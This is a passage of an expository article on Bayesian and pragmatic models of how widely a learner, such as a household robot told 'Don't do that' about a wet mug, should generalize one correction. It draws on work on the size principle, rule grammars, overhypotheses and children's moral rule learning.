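# Pragmatic and Bayesian models of how far to generalize a single correction

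## One correction, many possible rules

A correction is feedback that marks something a learner did as wrong, with or without saying why. It usually concerns one act on one occasion. To decide what to do on other occasions, the learner has to guess the correction's scope, the set of actions and situations to which the rule behind it applies. Psychologists and computer scientists model this guess as Bayesian inference, in which the learner starts with a set of possible rules, some more plausible than others, and weighs them by how well each would explain the correction. Some models are also pragmatic, in the linguist's sense that the learner reasons about why the corrector gave this feedback in these words.

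Suppose a household robot sets a wet mug on an oak table, and its owner says, "Don't do that." The robot also put a wet thing on bare wood, and it put an object on a piece of furniture. All three action descriptions are true, but each covers a different set of actions, and "that" could refer to any of them.

Children face the same difficulty constantly. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, note that young children rarely receive explicit instruction about moral rules and typically hear only "no!" or "don't!" They cite *Portraits of Early Moral Sensibility in Two Children's Everyday Conversations*, by Cole Wright and Bartsch (2008), which is limited evidence because its 1,333 moral conversations come from only two children, who often gave or asked for reasons. Dahl (2016) provides firmer numbers in *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants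 from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*. Observers filmed 26 American families, most of them college-educated, when the infant was between 14 and 24 months old. Mothers stepped in about ten times an hour. They gave a reason in 41% of cases, but few of those reasons stated a general rule, such as "We don't run in the stairs." Dahl's figures imply that mothers stated a general rule in roughly one case in twenty. A command such as "Don't hit your brother" doesn't tell the child whether hitting the dog is also forbidden. This matters in practice because pets were the victims in 17% of the cases where a child hurt someone.

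### Three rules that fit the remark

A candidate rule, or hypothesis, is a rule that could explain the correction. The models represent it by the set of actions it forbids. Suppose the robot has 100 possible actions, all equally likely to come up, and three rules could explain the owner's remark. Two other actions, putting a wet vase on a bare pine shelf and putting a dry book on the oak table, will show how the rules differ.

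| Rule | Forbids | Actions forbidden | Prior | Wet vase on pine shelf | Dry book on oak table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (narrow) | wet mugs on the oak table | 2 | 0.2 | allowed | allowed |
| M (middle) | wet things on bare wood | 10 | 0.5 | forbidden | allowed |
| B (broad) | anything on the furniture | 50 | 0.3 | forbidden | forbidden |

These rules are nested. M forbids everything N forbids, and B forbids everything M forbids and more. Partington and colleagues use the same arrangement for a different question, whether a rule applies to one social group or to everybody. Candidate rules can also overlap without being nested. In *CRAFT*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table, and is told "Not there." The owner may want drinks kept away from the laptop or away from the edge. Moving the laptop to the middle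 of the table doesn't change the household's actual rule, but the original spot is then fine under the laptop rule and still wrong under the edge rule.

### Bayes' rule

The prior is the learner's belief in a rule before the correction. The likelihood is the probability of the correction if that rule holds, and the posterior is the belief in the rule afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

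Here h is a candidate rule, d is the correction, and the sum runs over all the candidates. The formula multiplies each rule's prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total of these products so that the results add up to one. The priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 are assumptions for now, and they divide the probability only among rules that forbid the mug. A longer list would include rules that permit wet mugs on oak, but the owner's objection rules those out.

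The likelihood depends on how we assume the correction came about. The simplest assumption is that the robot chose the action for its own reasons and the owner objects to exactly the actions that break the rule. Then all three rules make the objection certain, so all three likelihoods are 1, the posterior equals the prior, and "Don't do that" doesn't help distinguish N, M and B. Only the priors or a richer assumption about the example and the words can distinguish them, such as the assumption that the owner picked the mug in order to teach something.

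Further evidence does separate them. Suppose the robot next sets a dry book on the table in full view and the owner says nothing. Under B the owner should have objected, so B's probability falls to zero, while N's rises to 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29, and M's to about 0.71. But real owners overlook things, and robots misperceive scenes. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by giving a verdict that contradicts a rule a likelihood of 0.05 instead of zero. This lets a wrongly rejected rule recover with later evidence, and in the mug example it would leave B with a posterior of about 0.02.

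### Hypothesis averaging

The robot can usually decide whether it may put a vase on a shelf without knowing which rule is right. Hypothesis averaging computes the probability that the owner's rule forbids a new action by adding up the posterior probabilities of all the candidate rules that forbid it. M and B both forbid the wet vase, so the probability is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. Only B forbids the dry book, so the probability is 0.3.

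A learner that instead used only the most probable rule would choose M. It would treat the vase as certainly forbidden and the book as certainly allowed, ignoring the 30% chance that the book is forbidden. Averaging also produces graded probabilities, even though each rule simply forbids or allows an action. The two actions under N get probability 1, the eight others under M get 0.8, the forty more under B get 0.3, and the remaining fifty get zero.

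The approach began with gradients of this kind. *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science* (Shepard, 1987) reported that the probability of generalizing a learned response from one stimulus to another falls roughly exponentially with the psychological distance between them. In the derivation, as summarized in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization* (Shepard and Kannappan, 1990), the learner assumes the original stimulus lies in a "consequential" region of unknown location, size and shape. The farther away a second stimulus is, the fewer of the possible regions contain both. In 2001, Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths recast the theory as Bayesian inference over sets of any kind, from any number of examples. This allows hypotheses like "wet things on bare wood", which is hard to represent as a region in a space of sensations.

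### Two kinds of error

A learner over-generalizes when it rules out something the corrector would allow, and under-generalizes when it permits something the corrector would forbid. If the owner's rule is M but the robot follows B, it gives up 40 harmless actions. If it follows N, it will take 8 actions it should not.

Over-generalization is harder to notice than under-generalization. The robot is corrected if it under-generalizes and puts the wet vase on the shelf, but nobody corrects it if it over-generalizes and leaves the book where it was. This difference is built into the set-up in *CRAFT*, where the robot receives a verdict only on actions it completes and so learns nothing from holding off. Over-generalization can therefore persist for a long time without any evidence against it.

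Whether it is worse to generalize a correction too narrowly or too broadly can depend on how often situations repeat. In simulated tabletop tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared a memory that applied each verdict only to similar-looking scenes with a learner that generalized from verdicts using some 1,800 possible rules, plus a simple regression for cases where the rules failed. Each job scored +1 for an acceptable action, −1 for an unacceptable one and 0 for holding off. The rule learner averaged 0.059 points per job more than the memory when every scene was new, but 0.033 less when about 62% of jobs repeated an earlier scene. Both comparisons were post hoc and used generated rules and simulated feedback, but the pattern is what one would expect if broad inference helps in new scenes and interferes when the learner already has the exact answer.

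### From belief to action

A probability of 0.3 does not by itself tell the robot whether to put the book down. That depends on what each mistake costs. Let a be the cost of avoiding an action needlessly, b the cost of a violation, and p the probability that the owner's rule forbids the action. Avoiding has an expected loss of (1 − p)a, and going ahead has an expected loss of pb. Avoiding is better when pb exceeds (1 − p)a, that is, when

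p > a / (a + b)

With a = 1 and b = 4, the threshold is 1/5, or 0.2. The vase, at 0.8, is well above it, and avoiding the vase has an expected loss of 0.2, against 3.2 for going ahead. The book, at 0.3, is also above the threshold, with an expected loss of 0.7 for avoiding it and 1.2 for going ahead. The robot should therefore leave the book alone, even though the owner would probably not mind. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) illustrates the same reasoning with a bank that refuses a large credit card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

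With these costs, the robot avoids all 50 actions under B, just as it would if it were sure of that broad rule, even though it gives B a probability of only 0.3. An observer could not tell whether the robot had drawn too broad a conclusion or had drawn a sensible one and was being careful. This matters when interpreting experiments, because a learner's refusals reflect its costs as well as its beliefs. The robot will stop avoiding the book only if the probability of B falls below 0.2 or the costs change.

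### When a question is worth its price

The robot can also ask the owner. A truthful answer lets it avoid both mistakes, so asking about a single action is worth the loss the robot would expect from its better option if it didn't ask. That loss is 0.2 for the vase and 0.7 for the book. If the owner's time and irritation count as a loss of 0.5, asking is worthwhile for the book but not for the vase. *Value of Information* (2026) describes the same trade-off for language-model agents in terms of how ambiguous the request is, how bad a wrong action would be, and how much effort an answer takes.

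With that penalty for asking, the robot should go ahead when p is below 0.125, ask when p is between 0.125 and 0.5, and avoid the action without asking when p is higher. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, worked out this kind of three-way choice for LookOut, a program that read incoming email and could do nothing, ask whether the user wanted an appointment made, or draft one without asking. LookOut's thresholds change with circumstances. An unwanted interruption is more disruptive when the user is deep in other work, so the program requires a higher probability that its help is wanted before it acts. Similarly, an heirloom table would raise b and lower the probability at which the robot should hold back.

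An answer can be informative but useless for a particular decision. Suppose the robot asks about the book and hears that books are fine. This rules out B and lowers the probability that the rule forbids the vase from 0.8 to about 0.71, but the robot would avoid the vase either way. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) object for this reason to systems that choose questions by how much uncertainty they remove. Their own system asks only when the expected benefit of the answer, minus a penalty for obtaining it, is greater than that of acting at once. On a household-planning benchmark, with a language model playing the user, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

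Judging a question by a single decision undervalues it if the answer will be useful again. The scoring in *CRAFT* amounts to a = b = 1, with 0.5 deducted per question. The better option in a single yes-or-no decision then has an expected loss of at most 0.5, so a question could at best break even. Yet allowing the main system to ask questions raised its average score in new scenes from 0.564 to 0.583 per job, even after the deductions. This is probably because each answer covered every action on the robot's menu and also informed later jobs. Similarly, a question with a penalty of 2 is not worth asking for one dry book but is reasonable for three.

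Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that when users could easily correct an answer, their system often calculated that asking a question had no advantage over answering and waiting for the correction. Similarly, if the robot's owner is in the room and the book will do no harm in the few seconds before an objection, b might fall from 4 to 1. The threshold then rises to 0.5, and going ahead has an expected loss of 0.3, compared with 0.5 for asking, so the robot does best to put the book down and see whether the owner objects.

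## How candidate rules are built and weighted

The three rules and three priors in the mug example did not come from the owner's remark. Someone had to notice that the robot had put a wet thing on bare wood before "wet things on bare wood" could be a candidate rule. A learner that faces unforeseen corrections needs a way to generate candidate rules and a way to weight them.

### One act, many descriptions

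An action description is one of many ways to say what the learner did, and each way picks out a different set of actions. The idea comes from the philosophy of action. A man in Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) is at once sawing a plank, sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks, making a squeaky noise and making sawdust. In Davidson's *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), someone flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, while Hornsby prefers to talk of different things that the person did. A learner faces the same problem on either view, because a bystander who says "Don't do that" to the man with the saw could mean the noise, the sawdust or the use of Smith's plank.

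Anscombe adds that a man may know he is doing something under one description but not under another. The robot may know that it is putting down a mug but not that it is marking oak. If the owner objects to the mark, the robot has to find a description it did not have when it acted. Descriptions can also include an action's distant consequences. Anscombe imagines a man who moves his arm to pump water into a house's supply, which poisons the people inside. Someone who shouts "Stop!" at him presumably objects to the poisoning rather than to pumping in general.

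The description of the mug incident can widen along at least eight dimensions.

| Dimension | Narrower | Wider |
|---|---|---|
| Object | this mug | any container |
| Property | dripping wet | anything short of dry |
| Place | the oak table | any bare wood |
| Time | tonight, with guests coming | always |
| Outcome | leaves a white ring | leaves any mark |
| Manner | without a coaster | with or without a coaster |
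| Who is acting | this robot | everyone in the house |
| Causing or allowing | putting the mug there | also leaving it where a guest put it |

The last row affects what the robot does when it isn't handling anything. On the narrower reading, the robot can roll past a guest's wet mug, and on the wider one, it has to pick the mug up.

It can also be unclear how strict a correction is meant to be. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) proposes that teachers often shorten practical advice to "Don't do A", and that learners then infer that A is impermissible when the teacher meant only that it was unwise. For example, a robot may conclude that leaving rings on the table is impermissible when its owner would just rather not have them there.

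### Why scope is more than width

The rules N, M and B from the mug example are nested, but most pairs of descriptions are not, so scope is not a single scale from narrow to broad. If each of the eight dimensions has only the two settings in the table and they vary independently, there are 256 descriptions and 32,640 pairs of them. One description contains the other in 6,305 pairs, or about 19%. In the remaining pairs, each description covers something the other leaves out. For example, "this mug on any bare wood" and "any container on the oak table" are both wider than "this mug on the oak table", but neither contains the other.

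Rules that describe outcomes are especially likely to overlap only partly with other rules. A fourth rule, X, is "nothing that leaves marks". X and M each forbid 10 of the robot's 100 actions, and six of these are the same, including the ones involving the original mug and the wet vase on the pine shelf. M also forbids putting a wet towel on the teak bath stool, which X allows because water doesn't mark that kind of teak. X forbids dragging the metal bin across the kitchen floor, which even the broad rule B allows because the floor isn't furniture.

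If the owner's rule is X and the robot follows M, the robot gives up four harmless actions and takes four that the owner would forbid. It over-generalizes and under-generalizes at once, even though M is exactly as wide as X. This cannot happen with nested rules, because a wrong choice among them is either too broad or too narrow. Telling the robot to be more or less cautious would trade one kind of error for the other without bringing it closer to X.

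If X is added to the list with a prior of 0.25 and the other three are scaled down proportionally, N has 0.15, M has 0.375 and B has 0.225. The probability that the owner's rule forbids the towel then falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The probability that it forbids dragging the bin rises from zero to 0.25, which is above the threshold of 0.2 that followed from the earlier assumptions. The robot now refuses to drag a bin because of a remark about a mug, which is sensible if the owner might have been talking about marks.

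### A grammar for rules

Writing out 256 descriptions is tedious, and the list would still leave out combinations such as "wet things on bare wood or hot things on lacquer". *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2007) replaces the list with a grammar. The paper models how people learn categories of objects, but the method also applies to forbidden actions.

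The grammar starts from primitives, which are simple features such as "the object is red". Production rules then say how to build bigger expressions out of smaller ones. In their version a definition is a series of alternatives connected by "or", each alternative is a series of conditions connected by "and", and each condition gives one feature a value. To generate a rule, the learner begins with the symbol for a whole definition and keeps replacing symbols until only features and connectives remain. Each replacement is a choice with some probability. The prior of the finished rule is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that led to it:

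P(rule) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

In the mug example, the robot can build candidate rules from a small grammar with ten features: wet, hot, metal, a mug, breakable, on bare wood, on lacquer, on the floor, on the furniture, and on the oak table. It first picks a feature at random, so each has probability 1/10. It then stops with probability 1/2, or continues with "and" or "or", each with probability 1/4, and picks another feature.

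The broad rule B, "anything on the furniture", takes two choices to build. The robot picks "on the furniture" and stops, so the prior is 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.05. The middle rule M, "wet things on bare wood", takes four. The robot picks "wet", continues with "and", picks "on bare wood" and stops, so the prior is 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/10 × 1/2 = 0.00125, a fortieth of B's. The narrow rule N needs three features, and its prior is about 0.00003.

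Shorter rules have higher priors because each additional choice multiplies the prior by a number below one. Longer rules are also more numerous, so each gets a smaller share of the prior. The ten one-feature rules share a total prior of 0.5, while the 200 two-feature rules share 0.25.

If N, M and B are the only candidates, their priors become roughly 0.001, 0.024 and 0.975, and the probability that the owner's rule forbids the dry book rises from 0.3 to about 0.98. Counting "wet and on bare wood" and "on bare wood and wet" as the same rule doubles M's prior, but B still gets about 0.95. Each "and" narrows the set of actions a rule forbids, so among rules built with "and" the shortest are the broadest, and a learner that favors short rules will over-generalize from its first correction. The reverse holds for rules built with "or", because each addition makes them both longer and broader.

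Goodman and colleagues average over all possible values for the probabilities of the choices, treating each value as equally likely, because they think any particular values, like those set by hand in the small grammar, would be arbitrary. One of their examples has nine objects with four yes-or-no features, five of them inside the category and four outside. The rule "the first feature is 0" gets seven of the nine right. Its prior is 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/288, where each 1/6 is the average probability of continuing once and then stopping, 1/4 is the choice of feature and 1/2 the choice of value. That is about 0.0035, although the paper prints 0.0017. A rule with two alternatives of two conditions each gets all nine right, but its prior is about 0.00000006, or 58,800 times smaller than 1/288.

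Evidence can overcome a handicap of that size. The model allows any example to be an outlier, and each example a rule gets wrong divides that rule's likelihood by eᵇ, where a larger b means that outliers are rarer. With b = 6, the simple rule's two errors divide its likelihood by about 163,000, and the complex rule has the higher posterior, 0.059 against 0.027. Both posteriors are small because even nine labelled examples leave the probability spread over many rules. With b = 1, the two errors divide the likelihood by only about 7, and one-feature rules keep the highest posteriors. After a single correction that both rules fit, the handicap would still be 58,800.

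People seem to have this preference. The model agreed well with human judgments in several standard category-learning experiments, and Goodman and colleagues cite a study by Feldman (2000) in which the number of features in a definition predicted how hard the category was to remember. But participants in such experiments typically see many labelled objects, often in repeated blocks, and are trying to learn a category, so it is less clear that someone who hears one "don't" has the same preference.

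Goodman and colleagues also suspect that each person ends up with one or a few rules, drawn at random in proportion to their posterior probabilities, rather than with the whole distribution. A group's average would be the same either way. If 30% of participants say that the book is forbidden, each participant may be 30% sure, or 30% of them may have settled on the broad rule while the rest never considered it.

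### What rules are usually like

A learner that has dealt with the same owner for a year should no longer treat every feature as equally likely. The philosopher Nelson Goodman introduced the term "overhypothesis" in 1955 for a general belief about what specific hypotheses tend to be like. Suppose every bag of marbles opened so far held a single colour, though the colour varied from bag to bag. One black marble from a new bag then justifies the guess that the whole bag is black, even if no earlier bag held black marbles, because the earlier bags are evidence that bags are uniform. In the same way, earlier corrections can teach a learner what this owner's rules are usually about.

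Averaging over unknown probabilities, as in the model above, makes this possible. To choose a feature in the mug grammar, the robot starts with a count of one for each of its ten features and adds one each time a rule it has learned uses that feature. If its earlier rules used features ten times in all, and five of those uses were "leaves a mark", that feature's probability rises from 1/10 to 6/20, while the probability of a feature that was never used falls to 1/20.

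Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, tested whether people form overhypotheses about the last row of the table, causing and allowing. An act-based rule forbids producing an outcome, and a consequence-based rule also forbids letting it happen. People lean strongly towards act-based rules. In an earlier study by Nichols and colleagues (2016), participants inferred an act-based rule after seeing just one person intentionally cause an outcome. Ayars and Nichols suggest that this bias is acquired rather than innate, because most of the rules people meet are act-based.

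In the first of three studies, participants learned either three consequence-based rules or three act-based ones, and then a new rule. Those who had learned the consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. In the second study, learning three consequence-based rules had a larger effect than learning one. In the third, participants read examples of either act-based laws or strict liability laws, which apply even to accidents. Those who read the strict liability laws were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

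These results show that people's expectations about rules can change quickly. They are weaker evidence about where the expectations come from, since a Bayesian learner born with a preference for act-based rules would shift in the same direction. The speed is hard to explain, because adults have already met a great many rules. If a learner's experience amounted to ten rules, one of them consequence-based, three more consequence-based rules would raise the probability it assigns to that type from 0.10 to 0.31. With 100 consequence-based rules in 1,000, the same three would raise it only from 0.100 to 0.103. Participants probably treated the experiment as a new setting in which their old proportions might not hold. A household robot should do something similar when it moves to a new home.

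Nichols (2021), in *Rational rules*, builds this into a wider theory of how people learn morality from evidence. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, finds the theory persuasive on the whole but points out that many everyday wrongs are omissions or foreseeable side effects, such as unpaid debts, unanswered emails and unwashed dishes. The explanation requires most of the rules people hear to be act-based, so if parents complain about unwashed dishes as often as about hitting, children should have a weaker bias or none.

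People do not favor the narrower reading on every dimension. Partington and colleagues showed 480 adults and 120 children members of one of two invented groups breaking an unfamiliar rule, and asked whether the rule applied only to that group or to others as well. Adults and children aged seven or eight took account of how the examples had come about, while children aged five or six mostly applied the rule to everybody regardless. Both adults and children chose the inclusive rule more often than a Bayesian model with no initial preference would. So people seem to start out assuming that a rule forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it, and that it covers everybody. A model with a single preference for narrow or broad rules would get one of these wrong.

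### Learning rules by watching

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, use a rule language in a simulated society where nobody corrects anyone. The learner instead watches others and assumes that they share a set of rules. This evidence differs from a correction, but the problems of building and weighting candidate rules are the same.

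In the simulation, agents gather apples from orchards beside a river that gradually fills with dirt, which slows the apples' regrowth. Some of the land belongs to particular agents. A prohibition in the rule language pairs a type of action with a condition on the result, as in "don't move to a cell that holds an apple and is not your property". An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline, as in "if the river is more than 30% dirty and you are a cleaner, clean it within 20 steps". Combining such conditions with a range of numerical thresholds gave 68 candidate rules, 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations. Each had a prior of 0.05.

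Giving every rule an equal prior is still a substantive assumption. Longer rules are not penalized, so "don't step on any cell with an apple" has the same prior as a version with two more conditions. Because the rules use seven different thresholds for dirt, 28 of the 68 candidates concern dirt in the river, and the learner therefore expects the society to care a good deal about the river before it has seen any evidence.

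The learner tests a candidate rule by comparing what each agent does with what that agent would probably do if the rule were in force and it were otherwise pursuing its own rewards. If an agent walks around an apple it could easily have eaten, a rule against taking the apple becomes more probable. The learner obeys a rule once its probability reaches 0.95. For a rule that starts at 0.05, this requires the observed behaviour to be 361 times as likely with the rule as without it.

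Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan ran 13 trials in which a newcomer watched three experienced agents follow five rules. The newcomer learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas trial-and-error methods need millions. It did worst on the rule that farmers must pay cleaners. The farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed, so the newcomer tended to conclude that the rule didn't exist, and its average confidence in it was only 0.4 at the end.

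The newcomer adopted false rules more often than it missed real ones. A quarter of the way through, it had learned 25% of the real rules on average, and 47% of the rules it had adopted were real. By the end, it had learned 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of its adopted rules were real. When only one real rule was in force, 6% of the adopted rules were real. The cautious robot with the mug doubted the broad rule but still avoided the book because it treated violations as serious. This newcomer obeyed only rules it was almost sure of, so its error came from mistaken beliefs rather than caution.

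Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons. The first is that the newcomer mistook a coincidence for a rule. The cleaners never let the river get more than 55% dirty, so agents never moved in those conditions, and the newcomer inferred a rule against doing so. The second is that the newcomer updates each rule as if it were the only one in force, because considering every combination of 68 rules would take far too long. If nobody moves when dirt is above 50%, the nested rules with thresholds of 50%, 55% and 60% all fit, and the newcomer becomes more confident in each one separately. A learner that compared them would see that one rule is enough to explain the behaviour and that the others add little. In the mug example, a robot that learned like the newcomer would take the same remark as strong evidence for N, M and B, and would obey all three, avoiding everything B forbids.

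The choice of candidate rules also affected the results of a further experiment, in which three learners started with no established rules and watched one another. They converged on shared rules, but many served no purpose. One of the most frequent was not to move while facing east. The agents could adopt this rule, which nobody would have thought to teach, only because the enumeration included it.

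Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that a large language model could supply the prior over rules instead of a hand-written grammar. Its training text includes a great deal about how people treat furniture, so it would probably rank "wet things on bare wood" far above "nothing while facing east". However, the weights would then depend on that text and be much harder to inspect than explicit values such as 0.05.

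### How much the first correction decides

A bare "Don't do that" does not change the relative weights of the rules that fit it. The table shows the size of this problem by giving the probability that the owner's rule forbids each of three actions, after the same "Don't do that" about the same mug.

| Source of the candidates and weights | Wet vase on pine shelf | Dry book on oak table | Metal bin across floor |
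|---|---|---|---|
| N, M and B, with priors set by hand | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| N, M and B, with priors from the grammar | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0 |
| The same grammar with a feature for marks, so that X joins the list | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| The same again, after earlier rules that were often about marks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 |

In the third row, the feature "leaves a mark" replaces "breakable". Rule X then uses one feature and has the same prior as B, 0.05. Without that feature, the robot's closest rule would be something like "wet on bare wood, or hot on lacquer, or metal on the floor", which uses six features and has a prior of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The fourth row uses the counts given earlier, with 6/20 for marks, and assumes that none of the previous rules mentioned any other feature of the mug incident.

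The probability that the vase is forbidden changes fairly little across the rows, because every candidate rule except the narrowest forbids it. For the book, the probability ranges from 0.14 to 0.98. With the threshold at 0.2, the robot avoids the book in the first three rows and puts it down in the fourth, even though the owner says the same thing in every case.

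## The size principle: why narrow rules gain from an example

A bare "Don't do that" leaves the weights of N, M and B unchanged only if the owner had no part in choosing the example. If the owner instead picked the wet mug out of everything the rule forbids, the remark is strong evidence for the narrow rule, because an owner with a broad rule would have had many other examples to pick from.

### Where the example came from

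Weak sampling is the assumption that the example arose independently of the rule and then received its label. Strong sampling is the assumption that someone drew the example at random from the cases the rule covers.

Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, explains the difference with a scientist who wants to know whether all twenty animals in a group have some property or only the five mammals do. If the scientist picks one of the twenty at random and finds that it is a lion with the property, he learns nothing about which answer is right, because the lion would have the property either way. Now suppose he instead sees an animal picked at random from those that have the property. The chance that it is the lion is one in five if only mammals have the property and one in twenty if all the animals do, so seeing the lion is evidence that only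 mammals have it.

In the mug example, sampling is weak if the robot puts the mug down for its own reasons and the owner reacts. It would be strong if the owner picked one action at random from all the forbidden ones, acted it out and said, "Don't do that." Real corrections are usually closer to weak sampling, since the learner supplied the example, but influential models of how people learn categories, words and rules assume strong sampling.

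### One over the size of the rule

Under weak sampling, the posterior stays at the prior of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and further wet mugs would not change it either.

Under strong sampling, let |h| be the number of actions that rule h forbids. The owner is equally likely to draw any of them, and the probabilities have to add up to one, so each has probability 1/|h|. Independent draws multiply. For n examples that all fit the rule,

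P(d₁, …, dₙ | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

and the likelihood is zero if the rule fails to forbid any one of them. Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, calls the consequence the size principle: a rule that covers fewer cases gains more from each example that fits it, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

For one wet mug, the likelihoods are 1/2 for N, 1/10 for M and 1/50 for B. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.1, 0.05 and 0.006, which add up to 0.156. Dividing by that total gives posteriors of about 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04. The table shows what happens if the owner puts the slip back each time and keeps drawing wet mugs on the oak table. Under weak sampling, every row would match the first.

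| Wet mugs drawn | N | M | B | Wet vase forbidden | Dry book forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.09 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

If the owner's rule were M, three random draws from its ten forbidden actions would all involve wet mugs on the oak only once in 125 times, so three such examples would be a suspicious coincidence.

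With the earlier threshold of 0.2, the robot puts the book down after one such correction, and after the second it also sets a wet vase on bare pine. More correction has made it less cautious, which is reasonable if the owner really is drawing slips at random. But if the rule is M and the owner is only reacting to a robot that keeps putting down mugs, the robot is under-generalizing because it is wrong about where its examples came from.

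The principle favors the smallest rule that fits all the examples, so varied examples can broaden the robot's conclusion. If the second slip is the wet vase on the pine shelf, that example rules out N, raises M to 0.98 and lowers B to 0.02. Weak sampling would also rule out N but leave M at 0.625 and B at 0.375.

### What the prior still has to do

Priors built from a grammar favor the broad rule instead. The small grammar gave B a prior 1,600 times that of N, and each wet mug multiplies the odds of N relative to B by 25. The probability that the book is forbidden therefore falls from 0.98 to 0.88 after one strongly sampled correction, to 0.50 after two and to 0.07 after three. A learner with those priors over-generalizes from its first correction even if it applies the size principle perfectly.

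The size principle can also favor rules that are too narrow. If we add a rule that forbids only the exact action the owner demonstrated, give it a prior of 0.05, and scale down the other priors so the total is still 1, its probability rises to 0.25 after one draw of that action and to 0.67 after three. The learner therefore needs a prior that favors broader rules in order to generalize. If every possible set of actions had the same prior, the best rule would always be the one that forbids only the examples seen so far.

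The principle also cannot distinguish between rules of the same size. M and X, the rule against leaving marks, each forbid ten actions, so the example of a wet mug does not change the ratio of their probabilities.

A rule's size is less definite than 1/|h| implies, because the formula treats every forbidden action as equally likely to be drawn. Suppose an owner whose rule is M would choose a wet mug on the oak as the example half the time, because mugs are what people usually put on tables. Each mug would then favor N over M by a factor of two instead of five.

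### Forbidden actions and permitted ones

A programmer could store the owner's rule as a list of permitted actions. The mug is then a negative example, a case that the list leaves out. The likelihood still depends on the number of prohibited actions, because the owner drew the mug from those. M permits 90 of the 100 actions and prohibits the other 10, so its likelihood is 1/10, as before. The same subtraction gives 1/2 for N and 1/50 for B. Dividing by the number of permitted actions, which gives 1/90 for M, would be a mistake. It would make broad prohibitions gain from a correction because they have shorter lists of permitted actions.

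When the owner draws a permitted action at random and says, "That's fine," the likelihoods depend on how many actions each rule permits. They are 1/98, 1/90 and 1/50. One such approval, of an action all three rules permit, raises B from 0.30 to 0.44. An approval has a much weaker effect than a correction because the permitted sets are closer in size.

Tenenbaum suggests handling negative examples by giving zero likelihood to any hypothesis that contains them. A weakly sampled negative example can only eliminate hypotheses in this way. In the mug example it would eliminate none, since N, M and B all leave the mug off the permitted list, so the robot would keep its prior. A programmer who treats the owner's objection as a negative example and uses this method has assumed weak sampling, perhaps without noticing.

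### Evidence that people narrow

Tenenbaum tested the size principle in a task designed to satisfy strong sampling. Six people saw dots on a screen and were told that they were random examples of healthy insulin and cholesterol levels. The healthy levels formed a rectangle, which people had to draw. Over 216 trials, they left a smaller margin around the dots when there were more dots, and a larger one when the dots were more spread out. A weak-sampling model predicts the same margin every time, and a rule of stopping at the outermost dots predicts no margin. The size principle, with a prior about the typical size of rectangles, closely fitted the average margins.

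In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016) argue that the size principle explains how children could arrive at moral rules narrower than utilitarian ones from scant and equivocal evidence. One of their examples is a die that lands on 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1, which Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2020) retell in *When in Rome, do as Bayesians do*. The die could have four sides or ten, but these rolls are (10/4)⁸, or about 1,500, times as likely if it has four.

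Act-based and consequence-based rules are nested in the same way. If every violation a child hears about involves producing an outcome rather than allowing it, the act-based rule gains support. May explains that the same argument applies to the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm. Making a classmate cry to create a diversion violates a rule against intended harm, while setting off the fire alarm, expecting that it will make a classmate cry, violates only the wider rule that also covers foreseen harm.

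The argument is less convincing for a single violation, which is all that participants in the 2016 work needed to infer an act-based rule. Suppose there are ten ways to produce the outcome and ten ways to allow it. One violation then favors the act-based rule by only two to one, and four favor it by sixteen to one. The ratio would be much larger if people allow far more things than they cause, which seems likely, but it is unclear how to count the things a person allows. The learned expectation proposed by Ayars and Nichols, that rules are usually act-based, would lead people to infer an act-based rule after one violation even under weak sampling.

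Partington and colleagues provide a better test because they invented the groups and controlled their sizes. The adults saw an island with about 100 inhabitants, some called Hibbles and others Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video then pointed out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and labelled each "This is against the rule." Participants judged whether other ribbon-wearers were also breaking the rule, then repeated the task with hats. The violators' group made up 20%, 50%, 80% or all of the island's inhabitants. The children saw only the 20% and 80% versions.

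If the rule covers everybody, the four violators are less likely to all come from the same group when that group is smaller. With equal priors, the odds in favor of this inclusive rule are the group's share of the population raised to the fourth power. The table compares that prediction with how often people applied the rule to the other group.

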